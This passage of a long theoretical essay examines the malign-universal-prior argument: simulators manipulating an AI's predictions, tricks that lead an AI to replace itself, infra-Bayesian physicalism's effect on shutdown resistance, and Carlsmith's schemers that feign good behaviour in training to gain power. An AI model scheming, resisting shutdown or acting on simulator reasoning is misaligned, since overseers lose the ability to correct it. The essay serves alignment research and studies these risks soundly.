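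He still doubts that the prior is malign in practice. The other world has to be simple, evolve life early, have a lot of spare computing power, and contain agents who care about universes they can never reach. Each requirement lowers the manipulators' weight by a number of bits that nobody has estimated reliably. This seems a fair assessment of the third premise. The argument has no obvious logical error, but it depends on the difference between two program lengths, and the uncertainty in each length is larger than that difference.

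### Premise 4: working out whom to influence

Christiano imagines our own descendants in the manipulators' position. They discover that a Turing machine with only 22 states computes all of their physics. Perhaps one civilization in a million thinks in terms of Turing machines, and the discovery suggests that those civilizations would give our descendants' world a high prior. Our descendants simulate the histories of enormous numbers of civilizations, find those that use a prior based on Turing machines for important decisions, and send each of them a suitable continuation of its data, without ever finding out whether any of it works.

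The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected in 2024 that this is impossible as described. No computer can calculate the universal prior, so the manipulators, who live in a computable world, cannot simulate anybody who uses it. They could influence the exact prior, but they could not predict how it would be used. They can simulate people who use a computable approximation, but a practical approximation would probably favour fast programs and so give little weight to the manipulators' program, which computes billions of years of irrelevant galaxies before printing anything.

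There is also a problem of self-reference. If the AI's method of prediction takes the manipulators into account, it has to simulate their world. They have to simulate the AI to foresee its predictions, and that simulated AI has to simulate them, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above it, because simulating a world involves much more than simulating the computer that runs the next level. By the time the manipulators' simulation of the AI reached the critical prediction, they would have long since missed the moment to send the false frame.

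One commenter replies that influence doesn't require a complete simulation. One of ten expert advisers to a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and exploit that, without building a copy of the government. The blogger answers that small errors in a model can have large effects. Engineers who treat the air around a wing as frictionless miss the thin layer of slow air at its surface, which greatly affects the forces on the wing. Approximations of approximations might likewise get worse at every level of the simulation. The commenter points to chess programs, which play well even though they look only a few moves ahead and then assume that both sides move at random. Both analogies are reasonable, and deciding between them would take a mathematical model of the situation.

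Existing tools offer only partial help with such a model. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. It avoids paradox by answering randomly where no fixed answer would be consistent. Another participant in the discussion suspects that any message the manipulators sent in this setting would be random noise, much as the only stable strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play at random. The commenter disagrees, because if the manipulators had 2^100 possible actions and only two were consistent with the oracle's answers, their choice would still carry 99 bits of information.

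Steiner has a more direct reply for the case where someone does gain access to the exact prior. The manipulators simulate our universe only up to the first time anyone consults the prior. Its answers have affected nothing before then, so the manipulators can see exactly which data the user is about to enter. For later uses, their program can list the earlier answers, which adds one bit to its length for each bit of answer. The non-manipulative program has to list them too, because no computable program can predict them all. This reply works, but it limits the danger to universes that contain an uncomputable device. Steiner therefore regards the malign prior as mostly a curiosity.

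Even manipulators who could succeed might decide not to try, because the simulations would use up computing power and civilizations with opposing goals would compete for the same influence. Christiano answers that the competition supports his conclusion. While few civilizations take part, the rewards are large and more will join, and by the time so many have joined that the rewards are small, they already control most of the prior's weight. This is a good answer to the claim that competition makes the prior safe, but it assumes that taking part uses few resources compared with the possible gains.

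He gives one reason to think that manipulating the prior would take few resources. Suppose the manipulators' program has 1,000 times the weight of the honest one, which gives it 99.9% of the total. If they flip a coin and make the attempt only on heads, their weight halves, but they still have 99.8% of the total. By trying with a probability of 1%, they would lose less than 7 bits and save most of the resources. Cohen objected that randomizing reduces the resources used and the benefits equally, as when somebody buys a $100 pair of shoes with a probability of 1%. That would be true if influence were proportional to weight, but influence hardly changes while the manipulators' program far outweighs the honest one. Xu uses the same idea to explain how a hundred rival civilizations could avoid cancelling one another out. Each would make the attempt with a probability of 1%, and the winner would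 get all the influence.

Cohen also objected that inhabitants who believed somebody was running their world to make predictions would expect the run to stop at the first mistake, so sending a false frame would be suicidal. Christiano replies that in his argument nobody runs their world. The AI only reasons about what such a world would contain, and the inhabitants lose nothing when the reasoning stops. But then their choice affects the AI only if it can reason accurately enough to predict what they would decide. Christiano admits that many people will find this the most doubtful step. He suggests that the AI might check by simulating the early history of such civilizations to see whether they commit to the plan.

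Xu observes that nobody would gain by manipulating the prior if every civilization concluded that it was malign and refused to use it. But someone could still gain if even a few civilizations were careless, for instance because they had so much computing power that they started using a close approximation of the prior on the day they discovered it.

### Premise 5: acting before the data refute the prediction

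Xu argues that the manipulators' program can predict a million frames correctly and then cheat without needing extra bits to specify when to cheat. The program for a lamp that goes dark after a certain number of frames does need such bits, but the manipulators' program contains only the laws and starting conditions of their world. Their decision to be accurate for years and then deceive follows from those, just as an engineer's decisions follow from the physics of our world.

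The deception can work only once. As soon as the camera shows the gauge past the red line, the program no longer matches the file and drops out of the prior. But the limits on total error still allow one false reading, which is enough for the manipulators if it was the one that mattered.

Kosoy describes what the manipulators might do to an AI that also chooses actions. Their hypothesis predicts that something wonderful will happen if the AI replaces itself with a different program, and something horrible if it does not. The AI therefore replaces itself. The wonderful event never happens, which would lead the original AI to reject the hypothesis, but the new program is already running and does what the manipulators want. An AI that only makes forecasts is also vulnerable, because the manipulators can choose a false forecast that leads people to do something irreversible.

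In a variation that Filan mentions, the hypothesis predicts disaster if the AI ever departs from one exact course of action. The AI never departs from it, so it never makes the observation that would prove the hypothesis false. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* supports this part of the argument by proving that an unlucky or adversarial choice of universal machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically. This can happen without manipulators, because a bad enough prior can discourage the exploration that would correct it.

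KWIK learning, in which the AI declines to predict when its surviving hypotheses disagree, would not be a practical safeguard. In the first table, the honest program is 2,632 bits behind the manipulators in the Game of Life. A threshold wide enough to keep the honest program would also keep hypotheses that disagree about almost any event, so the AI would hardly ever make a prediction.

### Whether a better decision theory would help

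Some readers think the fault lies in how the AI makes decisions. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that the AI should commit to never doing what simulators want. Manipulators would copy the AI's observations only if they expected to influence it, so if they could foresee that it would ignore them, the AI could give their hypothesis a probability of zero.

The objection to this policy is that it comes too late, because the AI needs a description of its situation before a decision theory can recommend an action, and it gets that description from its prior. Hypotheses that contain manipulators are not marked as such. The AI merely comes to believe that nearly all of its possible actions will have terrible results, and acts on this as it would on any other belief. It could dismiss the belief as manipulation only if it also believed that manipulators had produced it, and that second belief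 would have to come from the same prior.

An AI that considers only the direct effects of its actions is also vulnerable to this manipulation. If it thinks that 99.9% of its copies are in a simulation whose owners reward obedience, it will expect obeying to cause the best results.

The objection to the proposal seems decisive for the AI at the power station, because that AI chooses no actions and a policy about threats does not help it predict the next frame. The engineers could resolve to ignore manipulated predictions, but they have no way to recognize one. The proposal is more promising for an agent whose designers fix its policy before it forms any beliefs, because other civilizations might then foresee the policy and give up. Even so, a probability of zero is too low, since some civilizations might misjudge the AI or copy its data for other reasons.

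### Which premises simplicity over laws would remove

Matolcsi, who told the story of the Oracle, thinks the universal prior is not essential to the argument. Kosoy agrees, and in a review of Xu's post blames the Cartesian framework instead. Kosoy illustrates this with a story in which seven wizards summon an immensely intelligent being with no memories to save their world. The being soon understands the world's laws, but they don't explain why it is the being the wizards summoned rather than a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. It then calculates that many simple universes contain civilizations that would simulate exactly its point of view, and starts to serve them instead of the wizards. Kosoy thinks any agent is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, can reason about such civilizations, and has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations.

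Simplicity over laws would change how those hypotheses compete. If every copy of the AI got an equal share, the second premise would no longer matter, because manipulators would gain nothing by choosing an easily described place. The part of the third premise that depends on the bridge rule would also drop out, since the honest program would no longer need 2,800 bits to find the camera.

The rest of the third premise would survive, because manipulators could still gain from shorter laws or larger numbers. A Game of Life world would start almost 16,000 bits ahead of ours, and the fixed rule for locating the AI would have to cancel that lead by giving the camera's file a tiny share of the places in that world. Dai's trillion replicas would not need shorter laws. If the replicas and the original got equal shares, the replicas would outweigh the original by a trillion to one, with no penalty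 for longer pointers to offset their numbers. Simplicity over laws would also leave the first, fourth and fifth premises in place. Short programs would still contain agents, those agents might still work out whom to influence, and the AI could still act before the next frame proved it wrong.

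## Priors that treat the agent as part of the world

Judging a world's simplicity by its laws requires a fixed rule for finding the AI in that world. The self-location rules assign a probability to each place where the AI might be. Kosoy and Appel's 2021 theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is instead based on whether a world runs the AI's own program, and with which inputs. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the theory uses sets of probability distributions where ordinary Bayesian reasoning uses a single one.

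### How to tell whether a world runs a program

Under the theory, a world runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. Ogren (2025) illustrates this in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* by supposing that 7 × 9 were 42. If the physical world would still look exactly the same, then nothing in it has worked out 7 × 9. Nobody has typed the multiplication into a working calculator, done it in their head or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

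An agent can apply this test to itself. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy gives the example of an agent that wonders whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent compares the case where its program responds to a red room by raising its left hand with the case where it raises its right. If the hypothesis describes a different physical world in each case, something in that world is running the agent's program with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

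### An alarm and two programs

Suppose the AI at the power station outputs 1 to sound an alarm or 0 to keep it silent. Let R be the AI's program when the latest frame shows the gauge near the red line, and S the same program when the frame shows a safe reading. The alarm has two possible states, sounding and silent, and the outputs of R and S have four possible combinations. The last three columns of the table give the alarm's state under three hypotheses.

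| Output of R | Output of S | Gauge near the line | Gauge safe | Alarm disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| 0 | 1 | Silent | Sounding | Silent |
| 1 | 0 | Sounding | Silent | Silent |
| 1 | 1 | Sounding | Sounding | Silent |

If the gauge is near the line and the alarm is sounding, only the bottom two rows are possible. R outputs 1 in both, but the output of S differs between them. We can therefore infer the output of R from the state of the alarm, but nothing about S, so this world runs R. This means the AI's program is receiving a frame that shows the gauge near the line. If the gauge is safe, the same reasoning shows that the world runs S.

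If the alarm is disconnected, its silence is compatible with all four rows, so this small world runs neither program. The AI's output makes no difference in this world, so the AI can ignore this hypothesis when deciding what to do.

The test can also give intermediate answers. Suppose the wiring is faulty, so that the alarm follows R with a probability of 70% and otherwise sounds two times in three, regardless of what the AI does. The alarm then sounds with a probability of 90% if R outputs 1 and 20% if R outputs 0. The difference is 70 percentage points, so under the theory, the world runs R with a probability of at least 70%.

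### The definitions

In the theory's notation, γ is a complete list of program outputs, such as one row of the table, and Γ is the set of all such lists. Each list also assigns an output to every program that never halts, which is harmless because no observation could contradict that output. A physical state φ is a whole history of the world, and Φ is the set of possible histories. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one hypothesis can describe particles and another can describe fields.

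A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its weights can add up to less than 1. A hypothesis Θ is a set of contributions over pairs (γ, φ), so it is a joint belief about physics and the outputs of programs. The set must include every mixture of its members and every contribution formed by lowering a member's weights.

The bridge transform turns Θ into a set of contributions over triples (γ, α, φ), where α is the set of output lists that the physical state leaves open. A contribution belongs to the new set if it meets two conditions:

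1. It gives weight only to triples in which γ is a member of α.
2. It passes a substitution test for every function s from Γ to Γ. Replace each γ with s(γ), delete any triple in which s(γ) is not a member of α, and then drop α. The remaining weights must form a contribution in Θ.

A world runs a program if all the lists in α give that program the same output.

The substitution test ensures that every list in α is consistent with the physical state. Suppose the gauge is near the line and the alarm is sounding. Then α cannot contain both the first and third rows of the table, because replacing the third with the first would give a combination in which the alarm sounds while R outputs 0, which the hypothesis rules out. It can contain both the third and fourth rows, because replacing the third with the fourth gives an allowed combination.

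To choose a policy π, the agent needs a loss function L(γ, α), which says how bad each outcome is. Under a single hypothesis, the loss of the policy is

Loss(π) = the largest value of Σ ω(γ, α, φ) × L(γ, α), over all contributions ω in the bridge transform that are consistent with π

and the agent picks the policy with the smallest loss. If it has several hypotheses, it transforms each one and mixes the results according to their priors. This is where simplicity comes in, because hypotheses with shorter descriptions are meant to get higher priors.

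### Why one probability distribution is not enough

With a single probability distribution, the bridge transform would count every program as running. In the disconnected alarm example, suppose the AI assigns a probability of exactly one half to R outputting 1. The world is not running R, so α should contain both outputs. But replacing every 0 with a 1 produces a belief that R certainly outputs 1, which the hypothesis does not contain, so the substitution test fails. Only contributions in which the world runs R pass the test and have weights adding up to 1.

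If the hypothesis instead contains every distribution over R's output, from certainly 0 to certainly 1, the substituted belief is also in the set and the test gives the right answer. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that can't be given a single probability. The theory therefore can't be used to determine whether a world runs a program whose output the agent already knows. For an agent certain that 2 + 2 = 4, every world counts as computing 2 + 2.

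Sets of distributions also help with a more general problem. An agent that is part of the world cannot contain a complete model of it, so its hypotheses have to leave some things unspecified. Kosoy points out to Filan that a Bayesian who fills these gaps with arbitrary probabilities can reach wrong conclusions even about things it has modelled correctly.

Suppose each odd-numbered bit of a file is 1 with probability 0.9, and each even-numbered bit is 1 with probability one third. Hypothesis A gives the correct probability for the odd bits but doesn't model the even bits, treating them as fair coin flips. Hypothesis B gives the odd bits a probability of 0.8, which is wrong, but gives the correct probability for the even bits. For each pair, B gains about 0.08 bits of evidence over A on the even bit and loses about 0.05 on the odd bit. After 1,000 pairs, B is ahead by about 29 bits of evidence,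 so a Bayesian with only these two hypotheses believes B and gets the odd bits' probability wrong, although A had it right. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify 0.9 for the odd bits and allow any distribution for the even bits.

The agent then prepares for the worst distribution in the set. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as in the worst case, but this guarantee can be weak if the set is large.

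### What happens to the bridge rule

In the earlier illustration, the ordinary world's bridge rule took 2,800 bits. Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes those bits because it applies the same search for the AI's program to every hypothesis. Simulators therefore gain no advantage from easily described locations, and an exception to physics that begins when a towel covers the lens now takes many bits to describe.

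Hutter's world of consecutive binary numbers also becomes a less attractive hypothesis. It contains the camera's file, but its digits would be the same no matter what the AI's program output, so it doesn't run the program. For the same reason, a dust cloud whose motions happen to spell out the file doesn't run the program either. A hypothesis has more influence on the AI's decisions if it makes the AI's existence likely, so the AI can count its own existence in favour of such a hypothesis.

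The number of copies does not matter, because a world either runs the program on a given input or does not. A million simulations of the AI's inputs therefore count for no more than one. Kosoy defends this rule with the example of a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against cosmic rays. If two computers in different rooms count as two copies of an AI, it is hard to say whether this one computer also counts as two, or at what point two copies would become one.

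Ignoring copies also creates a problem. A short program that runs all other programs generates a world in which the AI's program receives every possible file, so no observation counts against this hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel answer that such hypotheses usually have little effect on the AI's choices, because everything happens in that world whatever the AI does.

That answer is less convincing for a world with manipulators in it. A Game of Life world still has laws almost 16,000 bits shorter than ours. Its inhabitants could run the AI on files copied from many universes and attach large consequences to its choices. Infra-Bayesian physicalism doesn't divide this world's weight among all its observers, as self-sampling would. Kosoy and Appel accept that manipulation remains possible, but they expect that without the penalty for the bridge rule, the manipulators' hypotheses will no longer be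 overwhelmingly more probable than the true one. This seems plausible if the two worlds have equally simple laws, but Kosoy and Appel have not shown it for manipulators whose world has much shorter laws.

We also don't know how many bits the theory saves, because a hypothesis still has to describe how physical states depend on the outputs of programs, as the table does for the alarm. Kosoy told Filan that the original article did not explicitly define a simplicity prior for such hypotheses, though one could be built along the lines of the universal prior. Until someone defines one and applies it to realistic physics, we can't check how many of the 2,800 bits reappear in the description of that dependence.

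### What the theory assumes in return

The agent has to know its own source code. An ordinary program can do this easily through quining, a technique that lets a program contain and use a copy of its own text. But the test searches for one exact mathematical function, and a human has no comparable text to search for.

The AI also has to be able to trust its memory. Someone could run its program on an invented file, and if the AI had to allow for every such copy, it could never learn anything from its past. Kosoy and Appel therefore hold the agent responsible for its output on a file only if the world has also run the program on every earlier part of that file, and each action recorded there is one the program would have taken. An agent that has been asleep or shut down can still meet this condition, but a Boltzmann brain with a lifetime of false memories usually would not. The rule makes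 learning possible by excluding copies with invented pasts from the agent's decisions. It does not show that such copies are improbable.

The most controversial assumption is that value attaches to computations. In the formula, the loss depends on γ and α but not on the physical state φ. Kosoy and Appel chose this because a loss function over physical states would reintroduce the bridge rule. Someone who wants paperclips does not care directly about quantum fields, so each hypothesis would need a translation from fields to paperclips. Manipulators could then exploit that translation just as they exploit the one from fields to pixels.

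A physicalist paperclip maximiser would choose a theory of physics in which paperclips are well defined, and want the universe to run computations of that physics that contain many paperclips. It would not care whether the paperclips were in the basic physics or in a simulation. When Filan asks about a quantum world that simulates a classical one and a classical world that simulates a quantum one, Kosoy confirms that such an agent's loss function can't really distinguish between them.

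This lets two agents with different sensors have the same loss function, and it lets an AI care about people it doesn't observe. But the engineers at the power station want the real reactor to be safe, and might reasonably object to an AI that valued a simulation of a safe reactor just as much.

### Why running more programs is never worse

The main objection to the original theory is to its monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer that fewer programs run. Kosoy calls the principle the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework.

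The principle follows from how the bridge transform treats hidden detail. In the table, when the alarm sounds and the gauge is near the line, α is left with the bottom two rows, which agree about R but not S. The substitution test also allows α to contain only the third row or only the fourth. In either case α also fixes the output of S, so the world runs both programs. The transform can therefore show that a program is running but never that it isn't. Kosoy allows this because any description of the world might leave something out. A description in terms of quantum fields, for example, might omit smaller structures beneath them that run further programs.

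Suppose the agent would prefer that S did not run. It judges each policy by its worst case, and in the worst case S is running whatever the agent does, so the preference has no effect on its decisions. The only preferences that can affect its decisions are those for more programs to run. For the alarm, this requires

L(neither runs) ≥ L(only R runs) ≥ L(both run)

and the same with S in place of R.

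It follows that destroying everything is the worst possible outcome, and that creating another world cut off from this one never makes things worse, however miserable its inhabitants are. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome, and if it has several copies, only the best-off copy counts. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to accept being shut down. This would be a serious defect in a theory meant to make AI safer.

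They suggest that humans, who can imagine lives worse than nothing, may not be perfect physicalists, or that the formalism may be wrong. They also suggest that an agent might rank death above the worst outcome because it can never be certain what follows its own death. In practice, they argue, the principle might do little damage. An AI that had learned human values would choose wrongly between destroying everything and a worse future, but things would already have gone badly if those were the only options. A more worrying case is an AI that serves several people by making a separate world for each. Alice's world might contain atrocities against Bob, and the AI would not count them as a loss.

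One of Kosoy's more ambitious claims applies the same principle to quantum mechanics. The account gives every measurable quantity a definite value, with probabilities given by the Born rule, but leaves the correlations between quantities completely open. The worst case is the one in which the universe runs as few programs as possible, and Kosoy believes this reproduces the usual predictions without many worlds. As of 2022, Kosoy had sketched a proof but written out only simple special cases in full.

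### Ogren's non-monotonic version

Ogren, who credits Kosoy with the mathematics, removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. In the original, which the 2025 post calls the liberal bridge transform, α can shrink freely. The new conservative bridge transform starts from the contributions in which α is as large as possible. This amounts to assuming that the world runs only the programs it has to. For the sounding alarm, the new transform keeps the α that contains both of the bottom two rows and drops the two smaller sets. The agent can now conclude that the world is not running S, and a preference that S should not run can affect what the agent does.

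The conservative transform produces beliefs about γ and α alone, which Ogren calls computationalist hypotheses. Such a hypothesis cannot assign high confidence to a program's result unless the program is running, so it can't specify that 7 × 9 = 63 in a world where nothing has computed it. Ogren also proves that a world that runs one program only when a second outputs 0 must also be running the second, provided the second has just two possible outputs. We would expect this of a reasonable definition, because something in the world has to check the second program's output.

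An agent of this kind can prefer that a program simulating a suffering person not be run. It can still learn something about the program by rougher methods than running it, much as we can often predict that an experience would be unpleasant without having it.

Under the liberal transform, learning more about programs or physics never adds possibilities. The conservative transform, which repairs the liberal one, lacks this useful property. Ogren gives a counterexample with a single physical state and a program whose output is either 1 or 2. An agent that doesn't know the output concludes that the world is not running the program. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the world is running the program, a possibility it had previously ruled out.

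Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. The example also suggests a safety problem. An agent that wants no suffering to be computed could become confident that none is being computed, simply because it knows nothing about how the relevant programs are connected to physics.

Nobody has proved that agents in either version learn well. In 2022 Kosoy described the kind of result to hope for: if some easy experiment would reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. Ogren's post still lists the lack of such results, called regret bounds, as the biggest gap in the theory, and describes them as essential for proving that an agent is safe. Nor has anyone shown that the conservative transform is the only one with the desired properties. The case for the theory therefore still rests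 mostly on how it handles examples.

### AIXI agents that predict their own actions

A more modest way to put the agent into its world is to let it predict its own behaviour. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside. Joint AIXI, the self-predicting variant that Wyeth and Hutter study, also treats each action as evidence, giving more weight to programs that predicted it.

The adversarial failure mentioned earlier occurs even in a trivial environment where each observation is one bit that repeats the agent's last action. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the universal prior never converges to the right prediction, and the probability it gives to the whole series of observations falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI avoids this failure because its prior gives a fixed weight to a program that copies each action.

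We can repair this case by rescaling the universal prior's probabilities for the next bit so that they add up to 1, as Müller does. The agent's predictions then converge to the truth in every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter do not expect this result to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

Both results allow an adversary to choose the actions. In practice, joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce the sequences that cause the failure. So the negative result does not show that the agent would behave badly, and the paper leaves open whether it would learn to behave well.

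*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses the underlying problem that joint AIXI is too hard to compute to appear in any of its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis, which the paper calls a universe, is a program that generates one agent's actions and observations together. These programs can consult a hypothetical device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions of the form "Is the probability of bit b after string x greater than p?" The probabilities come from a mixture of all programs that can consult the device. The definition is circular, but the paper proves that a consistent device exists. An agent that predicts with the mixture can therefore be part of a universe in the mixture, and its predictions converge to the truth.

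If two agents each have a program of 10,000 bits, the description of a universe in which they share one program can be nearly 10,000 bits shorter than that of a universe in which their programs have nothing in common. The prior therefore gives more weight to universes whose inhabitants resemble the agent. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. An agent with this prior, playing against an exact copy of itself, takes its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

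All agents that use the device must share the same prior. Each agent can consult the device only a bounded number of times per action, so it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. An older construction based on reflective oracles avoids both restrictions, but it lets programs that never halt contribute arbitrary probabilities to the mixture.

Both approaches still measure simplicity by the length of a program that prints one agent's stream, which now includes actions as well as observations. A program that simulates physics still needs a bridge rule to find the agent, and the rule must also specify which physical events count as its actions. Hypotheses must now explain why the agent acts as it does, which makes dust clouds less plausible, but a hypothesis in which manipulators run a copy of the agent can explain its actions too.

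The reflective universal inductor might even help the manipulators. One objection to Christiano's argument was that nobody in a computable world could simulate an AI that used the universal prior. The reflective inductor removes that obstacle, because programs in its mixture can consult the AI's own method of prediction. Manipulation might still fail, because the manipulators' messages might have to be random to be consistent with the device's answers.

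### Whether a Cartesian agent could learn physicalism

Designers might not need to build in physicalism if an ordinary Cartesian agent could discover it. The universal prior includes every computable way of predicting the camera's file, and one of these is to simulate physics, search for the AI's program and read off its inputs. AIXI can't use this hypothesis because AIXI has no finite program to search for. Kosoy suggests to Filan that an agent with access to a separate computer might avoid this problem, since a hypothesis could refer to a short version of the agent's program that the computer could run. As a toy example, if AIXI had a computer that could solve the halting problem, a short program on that computer would implement AIXI.

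For an AI with a finite program, the hypothesis has to include that program. With the earlier figures, this hypothesis would be shorter than one with an ordinary bridge rule only if the AI's program took less than 2,800 bits, or 350 bytes, even before counting the instructions for the search. Kosoy and Appel make a similar argument in general terms. By their measure, a highly intelligent agent must have a long program, so if it starts as a Cartesian it will give physicalism a very low prior. A physicalist agent likewise gives the Cartesian view a low prior, because it needs its own program to describe that view.

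One suggested remedy is to measure description length relative to the agent's own source code. This amounts to choosing a universal machine with a short built-in instruction for running the AI's program. The physicalist hypothesis would then lose most of its disadvantage, but only because the designers had chosen the machine for that purpose.

Otherwise the AI would have to learn physicalism from data, and ordinary frames give little evidence for it. A physicalist hypothesis and a Cartesian one with the same physics make the same predictions about the gauge on a normal day. They disagree about rare events, such as the first completely black frame, and about what simulators might do. An AI could therefore record for years without making up a deficit of several thousand bits. Kosoy thinks that starting as a physicalist would have advantages even if some Cartesian agents could learn physicalism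 by themselves, and that designers would need the theory anyway to work out what such an agent believed.

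## Whether trained AI systems inherit the problem

No computer can calculate the universal prior, and any AI installed at a power station will have limited memory and time for each frame. Whether it inherits the problem of a malign prior depends on which features of the universal prior it keeps under those limits. The most obvious difference is running time, which doesn't affect the universal prior.

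### Penalties on running time

In 2000, Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which lowers a program's weight as its running time grows. In a simple version of the idea, a program of ℓ bits that takes t steps to print the file gets the weight 2^(−ℓ)/t, so each doubling of the running time costs as much as one extra bit of length. (Schmidhuber's own version treats time in the same way but penalises length more heavily.)

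The table applies this penalty to two programs from the earlier comparison and to an engineering model that describes the station's pipes and gauges without simulating any atoms. A program that updated each of the universe's 10^185 Planck volumes at each of its 10^61 Planck times would take 10^246 steps. The manipulators have to simulate our universe inside theirs, which might take 10^30 times as many steps. The 10^30 factor and the figures for the engineering model are invented.

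| Program | Length | Steps | Penalty for time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators in a Game of Life world | 16,168 bits | 10^276 | 917 bits | 17,085 bits |
| Honest simulation of our universe | 18,800 bits | 10^246 | 817 bits | 19,617 bits |
| Engineering model | 100,000 bits | 10^20 | 66 bits | 100,066 bits |

This penalty reduces the manipulators' lead over the honest program surprisingly little, from 2,632 bits to 2,532, and both stay far ahead of the engineering model.

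The result changes if the simulation has to follow quantum mechanics. The known general methods for simulating quantum systems on an ordinary computer take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the system. If each additional particle doubles the work, it adds another bit to the simulation's complexity, and a gram of steel contains about 10^22 atoms. The engineering model is then far simpler than both the honest simulation and any manipulators' program that has to simulate our physics to learn what the camera recorded.

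A stricter rule gives the same result without quantum mechanics. Hutter's AIXI-tl, a computable variant of AIXI, considers only programs within fixed limits on length and steps per observation. A limit of 10^30 steps would exclude both simulated universes. For a proposed AI that works inside a sealed room, Cohen penalized memory use, assuming that modelling events outside the room takes more memory. If the penalty were one bit per thousand memory cells, a program that stored a value for each Planck volume would incur a penalty of 10^182 bits.

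But in each of these cases the honest simulation disappears along with the manipulators. This may do little harm when the AI is predicting a pressure gauge, since engineers manage without simulating atoms. However, the AI is no longer guaranteed to do nearly as well as every computable predictor, only the fast ones.

The speed prior also gives the AI strong beliefs about physics. Schmidhuber accepted this consequence and predicted that large quantum computers would not work well, and that a short, fast program would turn out to generate the quantum events that look random. He might be right, but an AI's limited computing power is a poor reason to believe these predictions.

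### Short laws and easy bridge rules

In an exchange with Christiano, Kosoy suggested treating the two parts of a hypothesis differently. The laws should be short but may be slow to compute, while the bridge rule should be easy to compute but may be long. The proposed prior draws a hypothesis in four steps:

1. Draw a program from the universal prior and let it generate a world.
2. Draw a number n from a distribution that often gives very large values.
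3. Build a finite automaton, a machine with n internal states and no other memory, and choose its transitions at random.
4. Feed the world's history to the automaton and treat what comes out as the AI's observations.

Slow physics is therefore still possible. Kosoy hoped that simulators would gain nothing by offering an easier bridge rule, because every hypothesis already has a large allowance for its bridge rule.

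Christiano worried about a short program that runs all other programs, since the automaton could then use its allowance to pick out any of them. Kosoy replied that picking out an n-bit program takes roughly n particular states, and that a random automaton with m states contains them with probability about m^(−n). For a 300-bit program and a million states, this is about 2^(−6,000), far below the 2^(−300) probability of drawing the program directly in the first step.

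That answers the worry, but the same formula seems to count against the proposal. If the honest bridge rule needs 200 particular states and the simulators' rule needs 100, the simulators' rule still needs about 2,000 fewer bits. Kosoy expected a theorem showing that two agents in the same universe with roughly the same information would reach similar conclusions, but had not proved one.

Christiano also pointed out that the manipulators have advantages besides the bridge rule, and feared that they would exploit any flaw the designers left in the prior. Kosoy was more optimistic, because manipulators from worlds that a flawed prior favours would tend to share the flaw and aim at similar worlds.

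### Reasoning about simulators without running them

Steiner's comparison of program lengths persuaded him that the ideal prior is malign, but he doesn't think real systems inherit the problem, because they use approximations such as AIXI-tl or trained neural networks, which give no weight to worlds they cannot simulate. A network with a trillion parameters does about 2 × 10^12 arithmetic operations for each word it produces, so a million words of reasoning takes about 2 × 10^18. Simulating a universe takes 10^246 steps, more than 10^227 times as many.

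The opposing view is that every capable AI already reasons about things it cannot simulate. Astronomers know a lot about the centre of the Sun without tracking its atoms. An AI might similarly conclude that simulators probably exist and work out roughly what they want, as Matolcsi's Oracle does. On this view, the danger extends to an AI that is learning what people value. If it thinks it is probably in a simulation, it may suspect that the people it observes are imitations whose wishes the simulators chose. The designers could tell it to ignore simulations while it learns, but they would first have to formally define which hypotheses count as simulations.

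Steiner doubts that abstract reasoning helps much, because the effect of a simulator's message on another universe is hard to predict without running the simulation. He allows for exceptions, though. If somebody wired a bomb to destroy the universe whenever the AI answered 1, we could guess that most simulators would prefer a 0.

He seems right about the mechanism. The universal prior weights manipulators by the length of their program, even if the AI has no reason to think anybody would build such a simulation. A real AI would have to infer that somebody would build one, from premises about civilizations it knows almost nothing about. But the Oracle's argument doesn't depend on simulated universes or bit counts, so limits on computing power do not block it. For a real AI, the danger depends on how it thinks about self-location and which outcomes it cares about.

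### What counts as simple for a neural network

A neural network turns inputs into predictions using many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them in small steps that reduce the error on examples. Nobody writes down a prior, so any preference for simplicity must come from the network's design and the training process.

Carlsmith distinguishes two senses in which a trained network's algorithm might be "simple". It has re-writing simplicity if it would be short when written in a language such as Python. Like description length, this measure depends on the choice of language. Parameter simplicity is roughly a matter of how few of its parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers the second notion because an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more free for other work that improves the score. He also warns against calling a hypothesis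 "simple" when we only mean that it had a high prior, since that makes Occam's razor true by definition.

Carlsmith considers schemers, models that behave well in training as a way of gaining power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this, so training could select whichever is simplest. He estimates that if a model already has 2^50 concepts, labeling each one takes at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal would then save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion. Under the universal prior, a saving of 50 bits multiplies a program's weight by about 10^15. But nobody knows whether saving 50 parameters would affect training at all, so we can't assume that a difference in bits matters as much in a trained network as it does under the universal prior.

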